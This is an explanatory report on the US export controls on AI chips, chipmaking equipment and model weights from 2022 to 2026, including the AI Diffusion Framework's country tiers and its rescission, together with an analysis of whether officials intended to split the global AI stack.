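# Biden's AI chip export controls and the question of a deliberate split in the AI stack

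## What did the controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 block?

Between October 2022 and January 2025, US President Joe Biden's administration restricted exports of the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make those chips. In its last days, it also restricted exports of some finished AI models. China was the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued the main rules in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025. BIS never enforced the last of them, the AI Diffusion Framework.

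The controls raised the larger question of whether Washington meant to divide the world's AI infrastructure into a US-led system and a Chinese-led one, or did so unintentionally. In such a split, two groups of countries would run AI on separate and largely incompatible technology, which goes beyond a shortage of chips in one country. The answer depends on what the rules required, what the officials who wrote them wanted and what happened afterwards, and these can differ.

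### The AI stack in 2022

The AI stack is the layers of technology that an AI service depends on. The first layer is chipmaking equipment, the hundreds of specialised machines a factory needs to print and etch circuits onto silicon. These machines make the processors that do AI's calculations and the memory chips that supply them with data. Programmers use the processors through chip software, the best known of which is CUDA, written by Nvidia for its own products. Data centres house thousands of chips, and cloud companies rent out time on them. Developers train models on this hardware, and companies use the models to build applications such as chatbots and translation tools.

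In 2022 companies from the United States and its partners dominated the lower layers of the AI stack. ASML of the Netherlands was the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supplied much of the other advanced chipmaking equipment. Nvidia designed most of the processors that trained large models, Taiwan's TSMC manufactured its leading AI chips, and the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung led in the fastest memory. China was stronger in the upper layers. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei ran large clouds at home, and Chinese firms trained their own models and served them to hundreds of millions of users. But much of this ran on imported processors, which made China vulnerable to the controls.

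### How a US export control works

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive item a number and the reasons for controlling it. Exporters check an item's number against its destination to learn whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, they apply to BIS, which reviews the application under a policy it has already published. For advanced chips going to China, the usual policy was a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS would refuse unless the applicant gave it good reason not to. For most buyers, the licensing requirement therefore came close to a ban.

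The Entity List restricts sales to particular buyers instead of sales of particular products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the first chip rule, describes it as a list of organisations that officials have reasonable cause to believe are or may become involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Representatives of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on it. They can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Sellers need extra licences to supply a listed organisation, often even for ordinary goods.

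Most advanced AI chips come out of factories in Asia, so neither list would achieve much without the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods that foreign companies make with US technology. Take a processor that Nvidia designs in California, TSMC manufactures in Taiwan and a distributor ships from Taiwan to Shanghai. The finished chip never enters the United States. BIS nevertheless claims jurisdiction over it if two conditions hold:

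- **Product.** The chip meets the performance limits on the control list, and it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. TSMC's advanced plants depend on US tools.
- **Destination.** The exporter knows that the chip is going to China, or into a computer or component that is going there.

The distributor in Taiwan then needs a US licence, much as if the shipment were leaving California. BIS also required a licence for a Chinese company to send an advanced chip design made with US software out of China for manufacture. Its reason was that such chips had previously ended up back with the Chinese military.

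### October 2022: chips, factories and people

BIS released the first round of controls on 7 October 2022 and phased it in over two weeks. It had already restricted sales of particular AI chips through instructions to individual companies. The new rule replaced those instructions with a general two-part test, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both parts.

One part measured processing. BIS multiplied the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and set the limit at 4,800. A chip reached the limit with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by length makes the two speeds comparable, because a chip can usually handle short numbers faster than long ones.

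The other part measured how quickly the chip could exchange data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. Developers split the training of a large model among thousands of processors because a single one would take too long. The processors must constantly exchange results, so a slow connection leaves them idle. The limit also covered chips that could be programmed to reach this speed, so a manufacturer could not comply by slowing a chip with a reversible software setting.

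BIS added a separate control on supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and can perform at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centres and chip designers.

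Had BIS stopped there, China could have replaced the missing imports by making similar chips at home. The rule therefore covered factories as well. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release for the rule, officials set out which Chinese plants they had in mind:

- Plants making logic chips, the kind that compute, with three-dimensional transistors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below.
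- Plants making DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the circuits sit) of 18 nanometres or less.
- Plants making NAND flash, which stores data without power, with 128 layers or more.

A supplier who knew that goods were going to chip production at such a plant needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even one not on the control list. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced the presumption of denial. BIS decided case by case for plants in China owned by multinationals, so it could still approve supplies to the foreign-owned factories already operating there.

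The same round of controls also required "US persons", a category that includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to get a licence before supporting the development or production of chips at these plants, even if the goods they handled had no US content. Earlier limits of this kind generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a weapons programme. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, had made such knowledge hard to obtain. It therefore required the licence even if the engineer or supplier could not tell what the chips were for. A year later it clarified that clerical and administrative work did not need a licence.

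Businesses objected to the speed and complexity of the controls. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule would damage US industry and that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Responding in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that controls imposed by one country alone can put its own companies at a disadvantage. The agency was less sympathetic to requests for more notice, arguing that six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts.

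### October 2023: a new measure and a wider map

The two-part test had an obvious weakness: a chip that failed either part went free. By its own account, BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as those inside them. In October 2023 it dropped interconnect speed altogether and kept the processing measure, now under the name total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

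TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. The ordinary speed on a data sheet, multiplied by the bit length, therefore gives the same answer.

Buyers could have got around a limit on TPP alone by buying more, smaller chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. If a processor with a TPP of 5,000 and an area of 830 square millimetres were cut into two equal halves, each half would have a TPP of 2,500, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 6.0. The two halves together could do the work of the original. Under the 2023 thresholds, each half would need a licence.

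| Treatment of data-centre chips for China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, with presumption of denial | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence, with presumption of denial | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Advance notice to BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The government had 25 days after receiving advance notice of a sale to decide whether it could proceed or needed a licence. Gaming and other consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt, and the few at or above that level required advance notice.

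The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the 2022 controls to Macau in January 2023, but a Chinese company could still buy through a branch in another country. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) announced a worldwide licence requirement for any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre in Singapore with a Chinese parent now needed a licence for chips that its neighbours could buy without one.

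BIS also extended the presumption of denial from China and Macau to the other 21 countries under a US arms embargo. It began requiring licences for exports to a further set of countries that it regarded as possible routes for diversion, but with a presumption of approval. These licences mainly let officials see who was buying. The law firm Mayer Brown's *BIS Expands October 2022 Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing* puts the total of newly covered countries at 40.

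### Four Nvidia chips under the two tests

Nvidia's products for China show how closely a manufacturer can design to a published threshold. The chip figures below come from Nvidia's specifications and, for the H20, from the trade press. The last two columns show the result of each test for a sale to China.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Area (mm²) | TPP | Density | Interconnect (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
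|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 826 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 312 | 826 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H800 | 989 | 814 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 148 | 814 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, narrowly met both parts of the 2022 test. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800, and the chip's interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

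Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept all the A100's processing power but cut its interconnect speed by a third. The H800 was a similarly slowed version of the H100, the A100's much faster successor. The H800 had more than three times the processing power set as the limit, but Chinese companies could buy it without a licence because its connection to other chips was slower than the rule's threshold. The slower connection was a modest drawback for buyers, since engineers can arrange a training run so that processors exchange less data. The 2022 rule therefore blocked particular products but still let China buy chips that were better than the A100 in most respects.

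Once BIS removed the interconnect test, both chips needed a licence on TPP alone. Nvidia's next attempt, the H20, gave up more performance. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 points below the level at which even the notice procedure would begin for a chip of its density. A second threshold covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 exceeds that TPP, but its density is below the limit because the rule counts the processor's whole silicon area, including unused parts. Nvidia built the H20 on the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of its computing capacity switched off. Dividing its TPP of 2,368 by the area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9.

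The H20 was far weaker than the H800 for training, with about 15 per cent of its TPP. But TPP measures only arithmetic, and the H20 also had a fast interconnect and about 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, roughly twice that of the A100. Memory bandwidth matters a good deal when a finished model answers users, because the processor then spends much of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory. The 2023 thresholds therefore limited training new models more than running existing ones.

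### December 2024: memory and the means of production

In its third round, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its processor thresholds and restricted what China would need to make advanced AI chips itself, starting with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data at great speed. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) called it critical to training and running AI at scale. The new limit applied to memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. It also covered foreign-made HBM, through the same foreign direct product rule that applied to processors. A Chinese firm with its own processor design and a domestic factory would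 now struggle to obtain the memory it needed. The H20 was again unaffected, because BIS applied the processor thresholds to finished processors packaged with memory.

The agency also placed controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment, including tools for etching, depositing, inspecting and cleaning, and on three types of software. Some of that software lets older machines produce advanced chips, so controls on new machines alone would have left a way to make them. BIS also clarified that digital keys that unlock or renew controlled software fall under the same restrictions as the software.

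Two new foreign direct product rules extended these controls to equipment from other countries. One covered specified foreign-made equipment going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and the other covered specified equipment in transactions involving certain companies on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it also wanted to reach machines containing components, such as chips, that no one could produce without US technology. For the specified equipment, any amount of US-origin chips was enough for BIS to claim jurisdiction. Ordinarily, US content must exceed a set share of a foreign product's value, so this considerably extended the agency's authority over foreign toolmakers.

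Finally, BIS added 140 names to the Entity List and modified 14 existing entries. The additions included Chinese toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) notes that some of the added entities were in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Companies had until 31 December, about four weeks after the announcement, to comply with the memory controls and the new foreign direct product rules.

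### What the three rounds left open

An export control applies when a product moves from one place to another, so a company in Beijing that rents processors in a Malaysian data centre and uses them over the internet has not imported anything. In 2023, BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were using restricted chips in data centres abroad. The headquarters rule stopped Chinese firms from buying the chips for their own foreign sites, but renting them from a non-Chinese owner generally remained lawful. BIS asked cloud providers for comments on possible further rules, including a duty to check who their customers were, but none of the three rounds of controls imposed that duty.

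Smuggling was already illegal but hard to detect. Chips are small and valuable, and a trader could buy them lawfully in a country with no licence requirement and send them on to China. Much of the system also depended on what the seller knew. To make it harder for sellers to claim ignorance, BIS published lists of "red flags", warning signs that oblige an exporter to look more closely. It added five in 2023 and eight in 2024, though these mainly help sellers who are trying to comply.

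The three rounds of controls denied China several lower layers of the stack but left most of the world's lawful access to US technology as it was. After October 2023, a buyer in the Gulf generally needed a licence and could expect to get it, while a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia or Singapore needed none. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set no ceiling on how many chips a country could accumulate. The controls also didn't require third countries to choose between US and Chinese suppliers, or attach conditions to the models and cloud services they used. The rules for other countries changed on paper in January 2025, when BIS introduced allocations of computing power by country, as explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

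## How did the AI Diffusion Framework sort the world, and what became of it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the country allocations in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. BIS required a licence for exports to every country, then granted exceptions that were generous for close allies and narrower for most other countries.

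The requirement covered the data-centre chips that already faced a presumption of denial for China. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so an Nvidia H100 made in Taiwan fell under US jurisdiction whether it was going to Paris, Nairobi or Shanghai.

### Three groups of countries

The names "Tier 1", "Tier 2" and "Tier 3" are common shorthand for groups that BIS defined through lists in its regulations.

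| Group | Destinations | Terms for advanced data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and Canada; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand; and, in Europe, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland | No licence for companies based there, on certain promises |
| Tier 2 | Everywhere else, including India, Poland, Portugal, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Small orders without a licence; larger ones under a ceiling or through approved operators |
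| Tier 3 | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial, as before |

BIS gave two criteria for Tier 1. The government had to have measures in place against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further interests shared with the United States. BIS left Poland and Portugal out of Tier 1, though both belong to NATO and the European Union.

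A buyer got Tier 1 treatment only if it was located in a Tier 1 country and both it and its ultimate parent were headquartered in one. An Indian company's data centre in London therefore still needed a licence, though BIS would presume approval. Companies that qualified had to certify that they would not pass the chips to firms outside the group, or rent such firms enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

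### How a Tier 2 buyer could get chips

A university or mid-sized company would probably have used the small-order exception, which allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the exception covered about 1,700 of them. The buyer had to order directly, not through a distributor. The regulatory text, reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, defines the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group couldn't multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

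Anyone who wanted more could apply for an ordinary licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for that country reached 790 million TPP, a total meant to cover 2025 to 2027, and would refuse applications after that. Every Tier 2 country had the same allocation, whatever the size of its population or economy. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its allocation as much as doubled, but BIS had listed none when it published the rule.

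Large data centre operators could also become validated end users, which BIS approves in advance to receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this programme to data centres in October 2024, and the Framework divided it in two.

National status let a company operate in one named country, and a company that wanted to build in two countries needed two approvals. It was open to firms based anywhere outside Tier 3. Each had a ceiling per country that rose every quarter until 2027:

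| Date | Ceiling per company in one country (TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need, then set these figures about 12 months, or one generation, behind that.

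Universal status was open to companies headquartered in Tier 1. A single approval let them build anywhere outside Tier 3, and BIS limited them by share of computing power rather than by amount. Each could put no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there. US companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

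### Malaysia as a worked example

Malaysia was in Tier 2, with an allocation of 790 million TPP over three years. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so licensed buyers there would have shared about 50,000 H100s. If one company had obtained them all and run them at 40 per cent of their top speed, it could have performed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold BIS used to identify the most advanced models, in about two months. The 1,700 H100s of a small order would take nearly five years to do the same.

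Suppose a US cloud company with universal status owned the equivalent of one million H100s. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could place up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in Malaysia. Those 70,000 would exceed Malaysia's entire allocation by 40 per cent without using up any of it, because BIS counted only chips it had licensed individually. Any company that owned more than about 713,000 H100s could have exceeded the Malaysian allocation in this way.

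A Malaysian operator could have done so too. With national status, its ceiling would have passed 50,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2025 and reached 320,000 in 2027, and several operators could have held that status at once. The country allocation was therefore a firm limit only for companies that could not get validated status or did not want to accept its conditions.

### What validated status required

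BIS set out those conditions in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of its regulations. The conditions matter more than the ceilings to the question of a split because they governed whose equipment an operator could use alongside American chips.

Under paragraph 3, applicants had to show that they had, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced chips and advanced networking equipment made by companies based in Tier 3. Chips counted as advanced if they met or exceeded the performance limits that BIS applied to US exports. Applicants also had to end any dependence on equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, lists as a security risk. Huawei and ZTE are both on that list.

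The paragraph also required validated companies, including those that were not American, to follow the US limits on investment in certain Chinese technology firms. They had to tell the US government about joint ventures and other cooperation with companies based in Tier 3, and about shareholdings and debts above a small minimum. Elsewhere in the supplement, BIS ruled out any ownership, control or influence from China. Nobody who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could have unescorted access to the data centre, and former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting.

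It is debatable how much of a large corporate group the equipment condition covered. Paragraph 3 placed the duty on the validated company itself. The application form called for a plan to "limit" the same equipment's entry into the data-centre environment and supply chain. That is a weaker requirement and could be read as covering one site. On either reading, an operator that wanted tens of thousands of American chips outside the country allocation would have had to give up advanced Chinese processors, at least in its data centres.

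The condition applied only to the largest operators, not to whole countries. A Malaysian telecoms company could have run Huawei's AI processors and still bought 1,700 H100s a year, or applied for a licence under the allocation. The supplement covered the hardware layers of the stack and did not ban hosting Chinese-made models.

The security standards were those of a sensitive government facility:

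- An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that the site met the requirements for US government cloud services holding high-impact data.
- The server core could have no windows, and the site needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
- Operators had to store the weights of the most advanced models on dedicated devices, and to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them.
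- Twice a year, operators had to account to BIS for their chips, facility by facility.

Validated companies also needed BIS's permission to train one of the most advanced models outside Tier 1, or to rent computing power for such training to a company based outside Tier 1. They did not need this permission to run finished models for customers, so a data centre in Kuala Lumpur could have served the strongest US models to the whole region while their training stayed in Tier 1.

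### The control on model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS put the weights of the most advanced models on the Commerce Control List for the first time, as item 4E091. The control applied to unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, with one exception described below. By default, BIS would refuse a licence to companies based outside Tier 1, reasoning that a single theft could put a model permanently into circulation. Companies based in Tier 1 could store weights at home or in a Tier 2 country without a licence if the facility met the supplement's main security standards. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on controlled chips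 made with US technology. The rule did not restrict using a model over the internet, because customers never receive the weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It said it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones, and thought their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks "for now". Developers could train an open model further and keep the result private without triggering the control, as long as the additional training used less than a quarter of the original training operations or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher.

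The exemption also meant that the threshold could rise. It makes little sense to guard a closed model if a better one is free to download, so BIS excluded every closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If a developer had published a model as good as a typical closed one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for closed models would have risen from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶. This applied whoever the publisher was, so a strong open release from a Chinese laboratory would have let American companies export weights that had previously needed a licence.

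### From non-enforcement to rescission

The Framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 for some security standards. On 13 May, two days before the main deadline, President Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. As Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported, BIS argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations.

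The announcement was a press release, but an agency needs a new rule to remove an old one from its regulations. BIS promised a replacement and left much unclear in the meantime. *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the agency had not specifically addressed what became of the control on model weights. BIS had, however, asserted broad authority over the use of advanced Chinese chips, having found that their makers had used US software, technology or controlled equipment without permission. Pressure against Chinese processors therefore outlasted the condition in supplement no. 10, and it no longer depended on an operator wanting validated status.

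Members of Congress questioned whether a press release could have this effect. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote it down. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO's head on 19 November 2025 to decide whether the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Act. GAO took up her question in decision B-337935. The review did not remove the Framework from the regulations, and companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the Framework. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the supplement was still in the US Code of Federal Regulations in late August 2026.

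BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had published plans for the rule to rescind parts of the Framework and set up something "more streamlined".

The long interval also created a problem for the China controls. The Framework had narrowed the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign branches to weaker chips, because the new worldwide licence requirement would cover the stronger ones. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a seller could argue that nothing in the text still covered an H100 sold to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS rejected that reading in guidance of 31 May 2026. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*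 (2026) explains that, in the agency's view, the 2023 requirement had applied throughout.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the framework on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

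The new rule removed most of the Framework, including several of its licence exceptions and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS kept an exception for companies that develop, make or store chips, which keeps supply chains moving, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS therefore still claims jurisdiction over an H100 shipped from Taiwan to any country, even where it currently requires no licence. It can extend the licence requirement to another country without first extending its authority over foreign-made chips.

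BIS immediately restored the older country-based requirements, which the worldwide licence had replaced, and began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It said these five countries posed a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The Commerce Secretary can designate further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

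The rule's other main control covers rented computing power, which the earlier rounds had not restricted. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS therefore regulated the chips according to their use. A seller anywhere now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 758 H100s, less than half of the Framework's yearly limit for small orders.

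BIS counts data centres that share resources as a single system, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among sites. An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it switches more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt. Data centres that already supplied more than the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

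### What has returned

| | Framework of January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries needing a licence for advanced chips | All, with exceptions | Those under the older rules, plus five more |
| Ceiling for a country | 790 million TPP in Tier 2 | None |
| Companies with easier access | Firms based in Tier 1, and validated operators | In the five added countries, US-based firms |
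| Operators' Chinese suppliers | Validated operators had to end their dependence | Condition rescinded |
| Operators' Chinese customers | Limits on training the most advanced models for them | Licence above 12 million TPP |
| Closed model weights | Licence from 10²⁶ operations | No control |

BIS is thus sorting third countries again, but with a short list of suspected transit points and no quotas. Poland and Portugal, which would have had ceilings under the Framework, are not among the five countries listed. Malaysia and Singapore, where a non-Chinese buyer needed no licence under the 2023 rules, are now subject to a licence requirement.

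The rules also favour certain companies again, but fewer than before. Under the Framework, a Japanese or French cloud company could have used universal status to build in Malaysia on much the same terms as an American one. In the five added countries, only American companies are now exempt from the licence requirement.

For operators outside the United States, the restrictions related to China have shifted from the equipment they buy to the customers they serve. Supplement no. 10 would have required the largest operators to give up advanced Chinese chips, while the remote-access control applies to any operator whose Chinese customers use more than about 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for those customers separate from the rest.

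## Did officials mean to split the AI stack?

A split in the AI stack could have been deliberate in more than one sense, and each possibility would have left different evidence:

- **A goal.** Officials wanted two groups of countries to run AI on separate technology. They would have called for separation in speeches or instructions, and cut off trade in ordinary chips and software as well as the most advanced hardware.
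- **An accepted cost.** Officials wanted something else, such as a military advantage, but saw that a split might follow and went ahead. They would have discussed that risk at the time.
- **Neither.** Officials did not want a split or see one coming. They would have given little thought to China's response, and Chinese firms' turn to domestic suppliers would have surprised them.

Much of the public evidence comes from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser throughout his term. His speeches call for some caution because he was also trying to reassure allies, companies and Beijing. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous.

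### The largest possible lead

Work on the controls began during the presidential transition, when incoming Biden officials were told to prepare controls on chipmaking equipment. They later extended the plan to AI chips. Several had already argued for such controls at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, became a key architect of the policy.

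Biden told his staff to "be surgical" and keep the controls narrow, former officials told The Wire China. On economic and technological competition with China more broadly, he told them to "go for the jugular". Neither instruction called for separate systems, and the two are compatible, since a few well-chosen restrictions can do a lot of damage.

Sullivan explained the aim in public on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, an approach he called a "sliding scale". He argued that this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also thought the sanctions on Russia had shown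 that export controls could harm an adversary as well as keep technology out of its hands.

BIS set fixed limits instead of a sliding scale, which would have let China buy better chips as American ones improved. The gap between the best chips and those China could buy would therefore widen with each generation, giving Chinese companies a growing reason to switch to domestic processors. Sullivan did not discuss that incentive in the speech.

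On 12 October, five days after BIS released the rule, Sullivan used a gentler slogan, "small yard, high fence", a think-tank phrase for strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy* (2022), he said the yard had to include "chokepoints for foundational technologies". A chokepoint is a stage of production that few suppliers control, such as ASML's chip-printing machines. He justified the controls on military grounds, saying China could use these technologies to develop nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles and autonomous systems, as well as for mass surveillance.

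In the same speech, Sullivan promised that the United States would "not carve the world into rigid blocs". He was talking about diplomacy, in a passage on working with any country that upheld the United Nations Charter, so the promise is weak evidence that he did not plan to split the AI stack.

Sullivan returned to the subject in April 2023 at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) rejected Beijing's description of the chip controls as a "technology blockade". He also said critics' description of Biden's economic policy as a project for America and the West that excluded everyone else was "just flat wrong", and he named India, Angola, Indonesia and Brazil as partners. Less than two years later, BIS put all four countries in Tier 2.

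### Two ecosystems

By October 2024 officials were finishing the AI Diffusion Framework, and Sullivan gave two speeches on consecutive days. In the first, back at Brookings, he said it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War, when rivals traded almost nothing with each other. Brookings' *Jake Sullivan on the US International Economic Agenda* (2024), a transcript of the event, records four questions that he said officials asked before restricting a technology:

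1. Is it, or will it become, foundational to US national security?
2. Does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors are trying hard to close, or is it behind and vulnerable?
3. Could competitors immediately find a substitute, at home or from another country?
4. How broad a coalition could Washington build around the control?

Officials therefore considered whether China could replace American technology. But the third question is only about immediate substitutes, which would make a control useless from the start. A control could pass that test and still lead China to develop a substitute over the following decade.

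The moderator, David Wessel, asked about the International Monetary Fund's warning that the world economy was fragmenting and might grow more slowly as a result. Sullivan acknowledged the risk and said officials had to manage it, but he did not think going back to the old policy was an answer. Wessel then asked whether he wanted China to be "walled off" in five years. Sullivan said he opposed "an extreme vision of decoupling" and wanted to keep a substantial economic relationship. These answers were about trade in general, so they show only that he knew of the broad risk and thought it worth taking.

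He was more specific about AI the next day at the National Defense University, a military college in Washington. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) warned that China was building "its own technological ecosystem" and that countries that joined it would find it expensive and difficult to leave. He wanted the United States to offer them a more attractive path before they went too far. He then previewed the Framework as a way to spread AI abroad while guarding against the risks, which he summed up as "protect and promote".

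Sullivan was describing two rival systems as a fact Washington had to deal with, and he wanted the American one to win as many customers as possible. The White House was blunter in the fact sheet it published with the Framework in January 2025, calling it essential that the world's AI run on "American rails".

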